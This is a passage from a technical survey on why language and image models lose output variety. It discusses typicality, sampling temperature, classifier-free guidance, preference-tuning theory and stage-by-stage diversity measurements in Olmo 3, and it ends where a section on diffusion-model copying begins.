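The experiment is less informative about whether the model would otherwise favour the average or the most frequent value, because the two are the same in a bell curve. A second version used a distribution with peaks at 35 and 65. When the best grades were near the overall mean of 45, the model's picks again averaged about 45. But the model could have produced that average by picking 45 every time or by picking values near both peaks in the right proportions.

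To test real quantities, Sivaprasad and colleagues took 500 concepts, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day, and asked GPT-4 for the average, for the ideal, and then simply for the number. In 304 of 444 usable cases (68 percent), the plain answer fell on the ideal side of the average. They compared this with a chance level of 50 percent, which is probably too low. If the three answers were unrelated random numbers from the same range, the plain answer would still fall on the ideal side 67 percent of the time. This is because the "average" would be the highest or lowest of the three in two cases out of three, and the other two answers would then both lie on the same side of it.

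Any error in GPT-4's reported average pushes the score up, so the 68 percent is much weaker evidence than its very small p-value suggests, even though the answers are not pure noise and each figure is the mean of ten runs. The glubbing experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set both the average and the ideal themselves. Some other models scored higher than GPT-4 on the real quantities. Llama 3 70B, for example, reached 73 percent as a base model and 78 percent after instruction tuning. In all five pairs of Llama models, the tuned version scored higher than the base, which suggests that post-training strengthens a tendency that pretraining already produced.

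In the earlier experiments by Bear and colleagues that this work copied, people also drifted towards ideals, but their ideals may not be the same as the models'. Across the concepts from those experiments, the size of the models' drift had almost no correlation with the size of people's (-0.02).

Sivaprasad and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how average, ideal and prototypical short descriptions of things such as teachers, dogs and vacations were. In 39 of 46 cases, the prototype rating fell on the ideal side of the average rating. However, in six of the eight categories, the mean prototype rating was higher than both the mean average and mean ideal ratings, whereas a blend of the two would fall between them. One of the three questions used for the prototype rating asked whether the description was a "good example", which may have made the prototype ratings more favourable.

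### Defaults that don't depend on typicality

Some requests have many correct answers and no typical one, yet models still produce one answer, a default, more often than the others. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave six open-weight models puzzles with between two and six solutions. In the main set, the models had to match five items (E1 to E5) with five values (V1 to V5) under rules that forbade certain matches. No solution to such a puzzle is more common in the world, more average or better than another. Even so, each model's most frequent solution appeared 21 to 47 percentage points more often than expected from random choice. Any two models had the same default on 63 to 91 percent of the puzzles, compared with about 30 percent if one of them had chosen at random.

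Hou and Tang explain the defaults by the order in which a search would reach the solutions. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cleo must each work on a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Cleo can't work on Wednesday. A search in name order puts Ann on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, which leaves only Wednesday for Cleo, so it goes back and gives Ben Wednesday and Cleo Tuesday. A search that starts with the person who has the fewest options puts Cleo on Monday, Ann on Tuesday and Ben on Wednesday. Both rotas are correct, but each search stops at the first one it finds.

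The researchers fixed their predictions for new puzzles before running the models. Where the two searches led to different solutions, the models' answers matched the fewest-options search more often than the name-order search, by 26 to 45 percentage points. Reversing the order in which the puzzle listed the values also shifted the answers to the solution predicted for the new order. When extra facts ruled out every solution except a rarely chosen one, the models nearly always found it.

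The explanation is incomplete even for these puzzles. For the five models with a reported fit, a mixture of eight search procedures accounted for 52 to 80 percent of the answers, and the rest looked like random choice. It is also unclear how far the explanation extends to open-ended requests, since a request for a metaphor doesn't come with a list of options to work through. But the puzzles show that different models can converge on an answer that has no special place in their training data.

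*When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) examined requests for a number between 1 and 30, a task that requires no search. Two versions of Qwen3-4B put about 80 percent of the probability on 17, while the larger Qwen3-8B split it almost evenly between 15 and 17. The preference depends heavily on the range. When the range was 1 to 40, Qwen3-4B answered 17 only 2 percent of the time, but switching off a single selected neuron raised the share to 77 percent.

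A default of 17 might still come from typicality. People asked for a random number may avoid round ones, and a model could have learned this from their replies. In a sense 17 could also be an ideal, because it looks more random than 10 or 20. Huang and Liu leave open how the preference arose in training. Their neuron experiments show how to change a choice, but not why the model learned it.

### Stored examples or summaries

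The evidence that models favour the most frequent answer is strongest for famous places, while the evidence that they favour the ideal one is strongest for the invented hobby. The average has the least support, since no favoured answer in these experiments was average without also being common or highly graded. This fits the finding by Voorspoels and colleagues that the average member of a category is a poor guide to what people consider typical.

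It is harder to tell whether a favoured answer comes from a stored exemplar or from a summary, because the request largely determines the form of the answer. A model asked to name a bridge has to give a particular one, however it represents bridges in general, and if asked for a number of hours it can return the average even if it has stored every example.

Invented answers are more informative. About a third of the answers in Pedrotti and colleagues' study never appeared in the Italian web text. Llama 3.1 70B listed a "white Scotch fir" and a "red California fir", which do not exist but follow the pattern of real names such as the Douglas fir. Like Ward's students, who gave feathered aliens beaks, the model combined familiar parts. It can't have retrieved these trees as stored members of the category, but it could have taken the pattern from a general rule or from one or two remembered names.

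Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, came closer to the recognition tests psychologists use. They gave six models a list of things such as birds and asked whether another bird was on it. Two models, Mistral and SOLAR, were less certain that a bird was absent if people considered it typical. Exemplar and prototype theory can both explain this, since a typical bird resembles many of the birds on the list and is also close to their average.

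Nosofsky could separate the two theories because the case that people classified most confidently was not the one they found most familiar. To run a similar test on a generative model, researchers would need to control its training data so that the central case of a category never appeared and an off-centre case appeared often. They would then ask the model for a member of the category and see which of the two it produced.

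## How do sampling and preference tuning concentrate probability on typical outputs?

A perfect base model would compare time to a river only as often as writers do. But developers and users usually change the model's distribution before anyone sees an answer. Some changes, such as lowering the temperature, sharpen it. Others preserve the advantage that likely answers already had, and others shift probability toward the answers judges prefer, whether or not those are typical.

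### Low temperature

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A temperature of 1/3 cubes each probability, which gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing by their total, 0.160, gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.9. The first answer goes from 1.7 to 4.6 times as likely as the second, but the order of the three stays the same. Two equally likely answers would stay equally likely, because lowering the temperature only increases the ratio between probabilities that already differ.

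This example treats each answer as a single draw, but the software applies the temperature to one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that this is not the same as sharpening whole answers. A variant of the paper's example shows why. Suppose a model compares time to a river 40 percent of the time, always in the same wording, and to a thief 60 percent of the time, split equally among three wordings. The first token determines which comparison the model makes. The table shows the effect of squaring the probabilities.

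| Answer | Original probability | Whole answers squared | Each token squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Thief, each of three wordings | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favors the river, which is the likeliest of the four wordings. Squaring the probabilities of each token starts with the choice between river and thief, and widens the thief's lead from 60–40 to 69–31. A low temperature can therefore make the most probable sentence rarer if another idea has more total probability. This difference matters below because the theories of preference tuning describe whole answers.

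### Guidance in image models

Diffusion models need another method, because simply reducing the noise added during sampling makes their images blurry. Most systems use the one that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the developer hides the prompt for a random share of the images, so the network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation, the software computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

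guided estimate = (1 + w) × estimate with prompt − w × estimate without prompt

The guidance strength, w, is zero for the plain model. The method is meant to sample approximately from this distribution:

p(image | prompt) × p(prompt | image)^w

The second factor is high for images that clearly show what the prompt describes. By Bayes' rule, the whole expression is proportional to p(image | prompt)^(1+w) / p(image)^w. The numerator is ordinary sharpening. The denominator penalizes images that would be common without the prompt, so guidance favours images that are both likely and distinctive of the prompt.

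Suppose that all images lie on a line, in a bell curve centred at 0 with a variance of 1, and that husky images are centred at 1 with a variance of 0.5. Squaring the husky distribution would halve its variance to 0.25 and leave its centre at 1. The target distribution for guidance with w = 1 has a variance of 0.33 and a centre of 1.33, so its most probable husky is further from the centre of all images than the average husky is. Ho and Salimans saw a similar shift in a simulation with three classes. The shifted husky resembles a caricature, and in the study by Voorspoels and colleagues, caricatures predicted people's typicality ratings better than averages did.

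Guidance does not sample exactly from this distribution, because the guided estimate at each noise level differs from the one this distribution requires (*What does guidance do?*, 2024). *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analyzes how guidance behaves when the images that fit a prompt form several clusters of different sizes.

Early on, when the picture is mostly noise, guidance pulls it towards the weighted average of all the clusters, magnified by the guidance strength. From there it is more likely to fall into the largest cluster. Small clusters still attract any picture that comes near them, but few do. The category average therefore influences which cluster the picture reaches, but the finished picture belongs to a particular cluster. In the last steps, guidance pulls pictures in the same cluster closer together, which removes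 differences in detail. Experiments with large diffusion models supported this account: strong early guidance reduced overall variety, and strong late guidance made fine details more alike.

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes guidance as approximate sharpening that suppresses the less common modes. That is a fair description of the overall effect, but guidance also shifts outputs away from other categories.

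### The distribution that preference tuning aims for

In a common form of preference tuning, the developer first trains a reward model to give higher scores to the answers that judges prefer. The developer then trains the language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the tuned model's answers. Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the tuned model and the reference model give to answer y.

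The quantity to maximize is therefore the average of

r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − β log π(y)

where r(y) is the reward. We can rewrite this as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and another distribution, π*:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the best possible result of the tuning. For any two answers a and b,

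π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Preference tuning multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. A smaller β weakens the penalty for departing from the original model, so the same difference in reward changes the ratio more.

This result describes perfect training, and real training runs may stop early. It also requires the penalty, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes is not used in all reinforcement learning.

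### Typicality bias in the judges

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this tendency is a major cause of mode collapse. They split the reward into an answer's true quality, q(y), and a bonus for typicality, which they approximate with the log-probability of the answer under the base model:

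r(y) = q(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The number α is the strength of the bias. The full version has a noise term as well, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Taking the base model as the reference, we can put this reward into the formula for π*. The bonus contributes a factor of π_ref(y)^(α/β), and the formula already contains π_ref(y) once, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

Answers of equal quality share the same last factor, so their relative probabilities depend only on the base distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α is twice β, the power is 3, and tuning turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 with no change in temperature. The bias works as a tiebreaker, so it matters most for requests with many equally good answers, such as "tell me a joke".

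To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token was also rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5. An increase of one standard deviation in the likelihood gap multiplied the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates of α were slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

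However, two equally correct answers may differ in quality, such as clarity, organization or completeness, and a base model may also assign higher probability to well-written text. Raters who cared only about quality could then produce a positive α. Zhang and colleagues also examined four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. That check did not control for quality, and the preferences in one of the datasets came from GPT-4, so the check provides little evidence about human taste.

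The size of α is even less certain than its cause. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the test used the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 for the average is equivalent to 0.0057 for the total. With β at 0.1, this gives an exponent of 1.057, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives 6.7. If a base model were 30 times as likely to choose a river as a thief, the smaller exponent would raise the ratio to about 36 and the larger one to about 8 billion. The test is reasonable evidence that judges favour probable text, for whatever reason, but it doesn't show that this bias is strong enough to cause mode collapse.

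### Small differences in reward

Preference tuning can also cause collapse when judges don't prefer typical text. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that common settings make π* put nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β at 0.01 the better one becomes exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely. Even perfect training with unlimited data would not prevent this, because the collapsed distribution is the optimal solution to the objective the developer set.

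In the usual reward model, the gap in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one to the other, so a gap of 0.1 means that only 52.5 percent of judges prefer the higher-scoring answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) expresses the same result in terms of these shares. Tuning raises them to the power 1/β, which is between 10 and 100 for typical values of β (0.01 to 0.1). The table shows the resulting odds when both answers were equally likely before tuning.

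| Judges who prefer the first answer | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 52.5% | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 million to 1 | 2 × 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

This also sharpens the distribution, but towards the answers judges prefer, which need not be typical. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one kind of answer had a reward of 0.75, while another had a reward of 1.0 but was initially nearly seven times less likely. When β fell below about 0.13, the initially rarer kind became more probable. Such collapse would favour ideal answers over frequent ones, which may help explain why the instruction-tuned Llama models in Sivaprasad and colleagues' study drifted further towards ideals than their base versions did.

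When two solutions earn exactly equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the optimum preserves any existing bias towards the more familiar one without sharpening it. Equal rewards are common in mathematics, where a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct solution that was 15 times as likely as another correct one before tuning is still 15 times as likely afterwards, whatever the value of β.

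*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer that had some probability before tuning keeps some afterwards. Those answers do remain possible, but one with a probability of 1 in 22,000 is unlikely to appear even once in the 50 samples per prompt that Jiang and colleagues collected.

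Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the KL penalty causes the loss of diversity. The usual "reverse" KL divergence averages over the tuned model's answers. Researchers often call it mode-seeking because a model too simple to fit the whole target distribution settles on one peak. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to this property and proposes other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a large language model is flexible enough to match a target with several peaks, so the shape of the target matters more. They show that the "forward" version, which averages over the reference model's answers, has a different target that can also concentrate on the highest rewards. Like the reverse version, it never raises the probability of a rare answer relative to a common one with the same reward.

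### Preference collapse

The reference model can distort the result even when the reward perfectly records what people want. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the tuned model almost entirely disregards minority preferences.

Suppose that a model has to suggest a drink, that 60 percent of people prefer tea to coffee, and that the reference model suggests coffee nine times as often as tea. At β = 1, the new ratio of coffee to tea is 9 × 40/60, or 6 to 1, so the model would suggest coffee 86 percent of the time even though most people prefer tea. At β = 0.1, the ratio is 9 × (40/60)^10, and the model would suggest tea 86 percent of the time. At β = 0.01, it would almost never suggest coffee. A strong penalty therefore keeps the model close to the reference model, while a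 weak one exaggerates the majority's preference. With this kind of reward at β = 1, the model would suggest tea exactly 60 percent of the time only if the reference model suggested both drinks equally often.

Xiao and colleagues looked for the problem in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and found that the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest length may be part of the reason. A text's probability shrinks quickly as it gets longer, so answers of different lengths can have very different probabilities.

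The evidence is weaker than it looks because a long answer in favour of tea may be extremely improbable in its exact wording, yet there may be millions of similar answers. Testing whether the model disregards people who prefer tea would require adding up the probabilities of all answers that recommend it. The multiplication by the old ratio is still a real effect, and it applies to whole opinions if all answers that express a given opinion earn the same reward.

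### Training for expected reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, traced the problem to the average reward itself, also called the expected return. They studied a simplified learner that chooses between complete outcomes and follows the exact direction of steepest improvement. The "advantage" of an outcome, a, is its reward minus the current average reward. As training proceeds, the ratio between two outcomes i and j changes at this rate:

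d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

A learner that samples an outcome more often gets more feedback about it, so each outcome's advantage (how much better it is than average) is multiplied by its probability. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains probability faster, which makes it even more common.

For example, suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5, and the rewards are 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The first correct answer starts out 1.5 times as likely as the second. Solving the equations shows that this ratio rises to 4.8 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1 percent, and to about 13 by the time it has fallen to 0.1 percent. The ratio keeps growing, but slowly, because both advantages shrink towards zero as errors disappear. If there were no wrong answers to begin with, both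 advantages would be zero and the ratio would not change. The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable is therefore too broad for equal rewards, though few real tasks lack wrong answers.

Sinha and colleagues also write that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty, as long as the objective remains the expected return. But a penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps the old ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers. The equation therefore best describes training with little or no penalty. In one of their experiments, a learner moved around a grid with four equally rewarded regions. When trained with GRPO, a standard method, it ended up with most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for exploring.

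Image models trained this way may have a similar problem. Liu, Huang and colleagues report in *DiverseGRPO* that image generators trained with GRPO become more uniform late in training. They attribute this partly to rewards that score each image only on its own quality, so producing varied images earns no extra reward.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations make different predictions about two equally good answers when one was likelier before tuning or sampling.

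| Cause | Ratio between two equally good answers | Answer that tends to win overall |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Usually grows | The likelier one |
| Typicality bias | Grows, and more so with a weaker penalty | The more typical one |
| Small reward gaps | Stays the same if rewards are exactly equal | The one that judges prefer, typical or not |
| Preference collapse | Stays the same | The likelier one, unless the reward gap outweighs its lead |
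| Expected reward, no penalty | Grows as training continues | Usually the likelier one among the best |

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by taking many pairs of answers with equal rewards and plotting the logarithm of each pair's probability ratio after tuning against its logarithm before. If tuning only preserves the old bias, the points should lie on a line with a slope of 1. Typicality bias also predicts a slope of 1 if a program assigns the rewards, but a slope of 1 + α/β if human judges assign them and the answers in each pair are equal in true quality. Feedback from expected reward would instead widen the gaps in probability with further training, even if a program assigns the rewards.

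GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. No human judged the answers, so typicality bias could not have affected the rewards. Under their formula, the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s. But with the ordinary penalty, all but one of the training runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured at the start. Collapse therefore requires neither typicality bias nor a gap in reward. One number's growing lead fits the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, although these runs included a penalty. Sinha and colleagues' equation for exact updates would always favour the number that started ahead, so any run that settled on 2 probably did so because of chance in sampling.

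Karan and Du's results bear on whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution. Without further training, they sampled whole answers from a sharpened version of that distribution by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and tending to keep the more probable versions. On mathematics problems, this nearly matched the single-attempt accuracy of models trained with GRPO. Given several attempts per problem, their sampler did clearly better than the trained models, whose attempts were less varied. Sharpening can reproduce much of the gain in accuracy, but it doesn't seem to account for all of the lost variety. The evidence about variety is indirect, because it comes from counts of solved problems and the sampler only approximates the sharpened distribution.

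We can also separate the causes by checking whether more data restores variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, for three of the four models, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two human answers. With enough human data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. They also prove that variety must approach the human level as a model's fit to human data improves. Preference tuning has no such guarantee, because more comparisons only make the estimate of the reward more accurate, and the model that maximizes that reward may itself lack variety.

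## At which stage of training is variety lost, and how much of the loss is error removed?

Many researchers first blamed the loss of variety on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference tuning that uses a reward model. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, for example, describes the loss as a side effect of RLHF and similar methods.

Much of the early evidence came from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then trained it further with RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they generated 16 summaries with each version. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning, but the two versions did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, based on how often sentences contradict one another.

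Kirk and colleagues' comparison started with the fine-tuned model and didn't report the base model's diversity, so it couldn't show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed. They also found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model reduced variety further, although the theory of preference tuning predicts that it should preserve more of that model's variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) then measured each step of post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity.

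### The stage-by-stage study of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, including the base model. Olmo 3 is an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its developer released a copy, or checkpoint, after each stage of training. They used 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics and programming to summaries and stories, and drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is one minus the average cosine similarity between the outputs' embeddings. They removed any reasoning text first, so the measure covers only final answers.

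Olmo's Think models reason at length before they answer, while its Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with rewards a program can check. DPO is a form of preference tuning that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives each change in semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the tasks.

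| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning therefore removed the most variety from both Think and Instruct. The averages understate this for open-ended requests. On the four sets of prompts that asked for stories, general help, views on contested topics and answers to real users' requests, supervised fine-tuning removed an average of 56 percent of the variety in the Instruct models and preference tuning removed 9 percent. Preference tuning removed much more from algebra, geometry and news summaries.

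The RL-Zero models improved much less than the final Think model, and a model that changes little will keep most of its variety, so their result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. They solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the Think model. Their stories were about as good as the base model's. Olmo's checkable rewards also differ from the learned human preferences in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

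### The breadth of the training data

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data used for fine-tuning. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million answers written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models' 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including three versions of GPT. Supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as pretraining, so a perfectly trained model would be exactly as varied as its examples. If QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 give similar answers, a model trained on those answers will too.

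The teachers may also have lost variety in their own post-training. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, had been through reinforcement learning. A student could then inherit the loss through supervised fine-tuning, and it would appear at that stage even though a different method had caused it in the teacher.

Comparing the released checkpoints can't prove that narrow data caused the loss, because Think and Instruct differ in other ways. The Instruct data left out reasoning and added examples of using software tools. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning also started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity. Instruct's 38 percent loss therefore reflects a partial recovery from that drop. Broader data may have caused the recovery, but retraining a narrow model on any different data might have done the same. A cleaner test would fine-tune copies of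 one base model on equally large sets of answers to the same prompts and vary only the number of teachers.

To test whether reasoning first caused the loss of variety, the researchers made the Think models skip the reasoning. They concluded that variety did not recover. Their results for mathematics support this, but the summaries became about twice as varied. For summaries of Reddit posts, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the recovered variety may be errors.

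In January 2026, the same researchers had published *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which varied the data and the tuning method separately. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested how well this carried over to news articles. After supervised fine-tuning on people's summaries of the posts, semantic diversity was 0.46. Adding DPO lowered it to 0.24, which fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that tuning on preferences reduces variety.

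A larger "teacher" model also wrote summaries of the news articles, which were used both as examples and as the preferred answers. With this data, diversity was only 0.07 to 0.08 after DPO and two similar methods. It was higher after two reinforcement learning methods, at 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. The data therefore mattered at least as much as the method. However, switching to the teacher's data also changed the subject from Reddit posts to news, which probably explains part of the fall. Fine-tuning on a mixture of human-written summaries of Reddit posts and news had already lowered diversity to 0.31.

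The wording of the summaries is more direct evidence that students inherit their teacher's habits. About 10 percent of the summaries from models trained on the teacher's data followed a template beginning "The article discusses", compared with 10.5 percent of the teacher's own summaries and about 0.2 percent of those written by people.

This may also explain why Kirk and colleagues saw such a large effect from RLHF. Their fine-tuning examples came from many different Reddit users, which would have left the model with more variety to lose. Similarly, Olmo's Instruct models had more variety than the Think models before preference tuning and lost more of it during that stage.

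Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, controlled the data directly. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each answer reflected one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained each model towards one side only. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made the models increasingly favour that side, even on new topics and when they answered in their own words. The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they no longer recognized which answer matched it.

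One-sided data can therefore narrow a model under any of the three methods. But Dierking and colleagues measured which side a model took, not how varied its answers were, and completely one-sided training is more extreme than learning from two teachers. Their experiments don't show how many sources a developer would need to preserve variety.

### Wrong answers removed and correct answers narrowed

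Some of the lost variety was never useful. Suppose a base model answers a mathematics question 16 times. Eight answers are correct and use two methods between them, while the other eight are wrong in eight different ways. If a tuned model gives 16 correct answers, split evenly between the same two methods, its outputs are much less varied, but it has lost only errors. If all 16 use one method, it has also lost a correct way to solve the problem.

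To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of all outputs, and then of the correct ones alone, on six of the Olmo tasks whose answers a program can check. Any fall in diversity among the correct outputs is real narrowing. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on four of these tasks, and its last column is calculated from the others. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, such as a minimum length. MBPP and HumanEval contain short programming problems, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

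| Task | Diversity of all outputs | Diversity of correct outputs | Share of the fall that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute 83 percent of the lost variety on IFEval and 38 percent on MBPP to real narrowing. Their average scores imply higher shares for both tasks, and the final Think model gives similar results, at 95 and 65 percent. On MBPP, 38 percent matches the share of the Instruct model's loss that comes from removing errors, so they may have swapped the two shares in the text. The average structural difference between correct MBPP programs also suggests substantial narrowing, falling from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the Instruct model and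 0.59 in the Think model.

The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the base model solved few of the problems. Researchers can measure variety among correct answers only on problems that a model solved at least twice, and for a weak model those are probably the easier ones. The figure may therefore compare the base model's answers to easy problems with the tuned model's answers to both easy and hard ones.

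Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked instead how many different usable outputs a model produces in a fixed number of attempts. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified only the input, and drew 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical results on every test.

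Preference-tuned models were more diverse than both base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning when the measure of diversity took validity into account. The advantage over supervised fine-tuning was clear for models trained with reinforcement learning but not statistically significant for DPO. However, the valid programs from preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from supervised models.

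These results are compatible. Suppose two models each make 20 attempts at writing a program. The first writes 5 valid programs, all different, and the second writes 18, of which 9 are different. The second model repeats itself more but still gives the user more to choose from. The quality test was lenient, though, since a program could pass it without doing anything useful.

### More varied words, fewer ideas

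The Olmo models' stories show most clearly why the choice of measure matters. Karouzos and colleagues measured lexical diversity by counting distinct sequences of one to five tokens and adjusting for length. Between the base model and the final Think model, the stories' lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final Instruct model scored almost the same, at 0.79 and 0.20. The tuned models told more similar stories in more varied wording, so a researcher who measured only lexical diversity would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

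Some of the lexical rise may reflect better writing within each story. The measure also gives a low score to text that repeats its own phrases, as base models often do at low temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the base model's lexical diversity was 0.36, higher than 0.23 but still far below the tuned models' scores.

Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. Post-trained models used more varied wording than base models, but their stories were more alike in ideas and themes. GPT-4.1 mini judged this overlap by comparing pairs of stories drawn for 100 prompts. Since the comparison didn't use embeddings, the fall in semantic diversity is unlikely to be only an artefact of them.

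It is harder to tell how much of this loss comes from removing errors, because no program can check whether a story is correct. A base model may stray from the prompt, which makes its stories more varied but not more imaginative. GPT-4.1 mini rated the final Olmo models' stories above the base model's in about 97 percent of comparisons, so the loss of variety came with a large gain in judged quality.

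Shypula and colleagues tried to account for quality by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality score of each. Preference-tuned models scored higher than both base and supervised models on this measure. But two similar stories can outscore two very different ones if their quality is high enough. Two stories with quality scores of 0.9 and a difference of 0.3 get 0.24, while two with quality scores of 0.4 and a difference of 0.8 get only 0.13. The result therefore doesn't show that good stories from tuned models are more varied than good stories from base models. Testing that would require comparing only stories that pass the same quality threshold, as Shypula and colleagues did for programs.

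## When does a diffusion model copy an example, blend several or make something new?

Copying is a separate problem from lost variety. Researchers understand it best in diffusion models, because they know that such a model would return only its training examples if its training succeeded completely. Real diffusion models mostly produce new images, so their originality must come from the ways training falls short.

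### Denoising and the score

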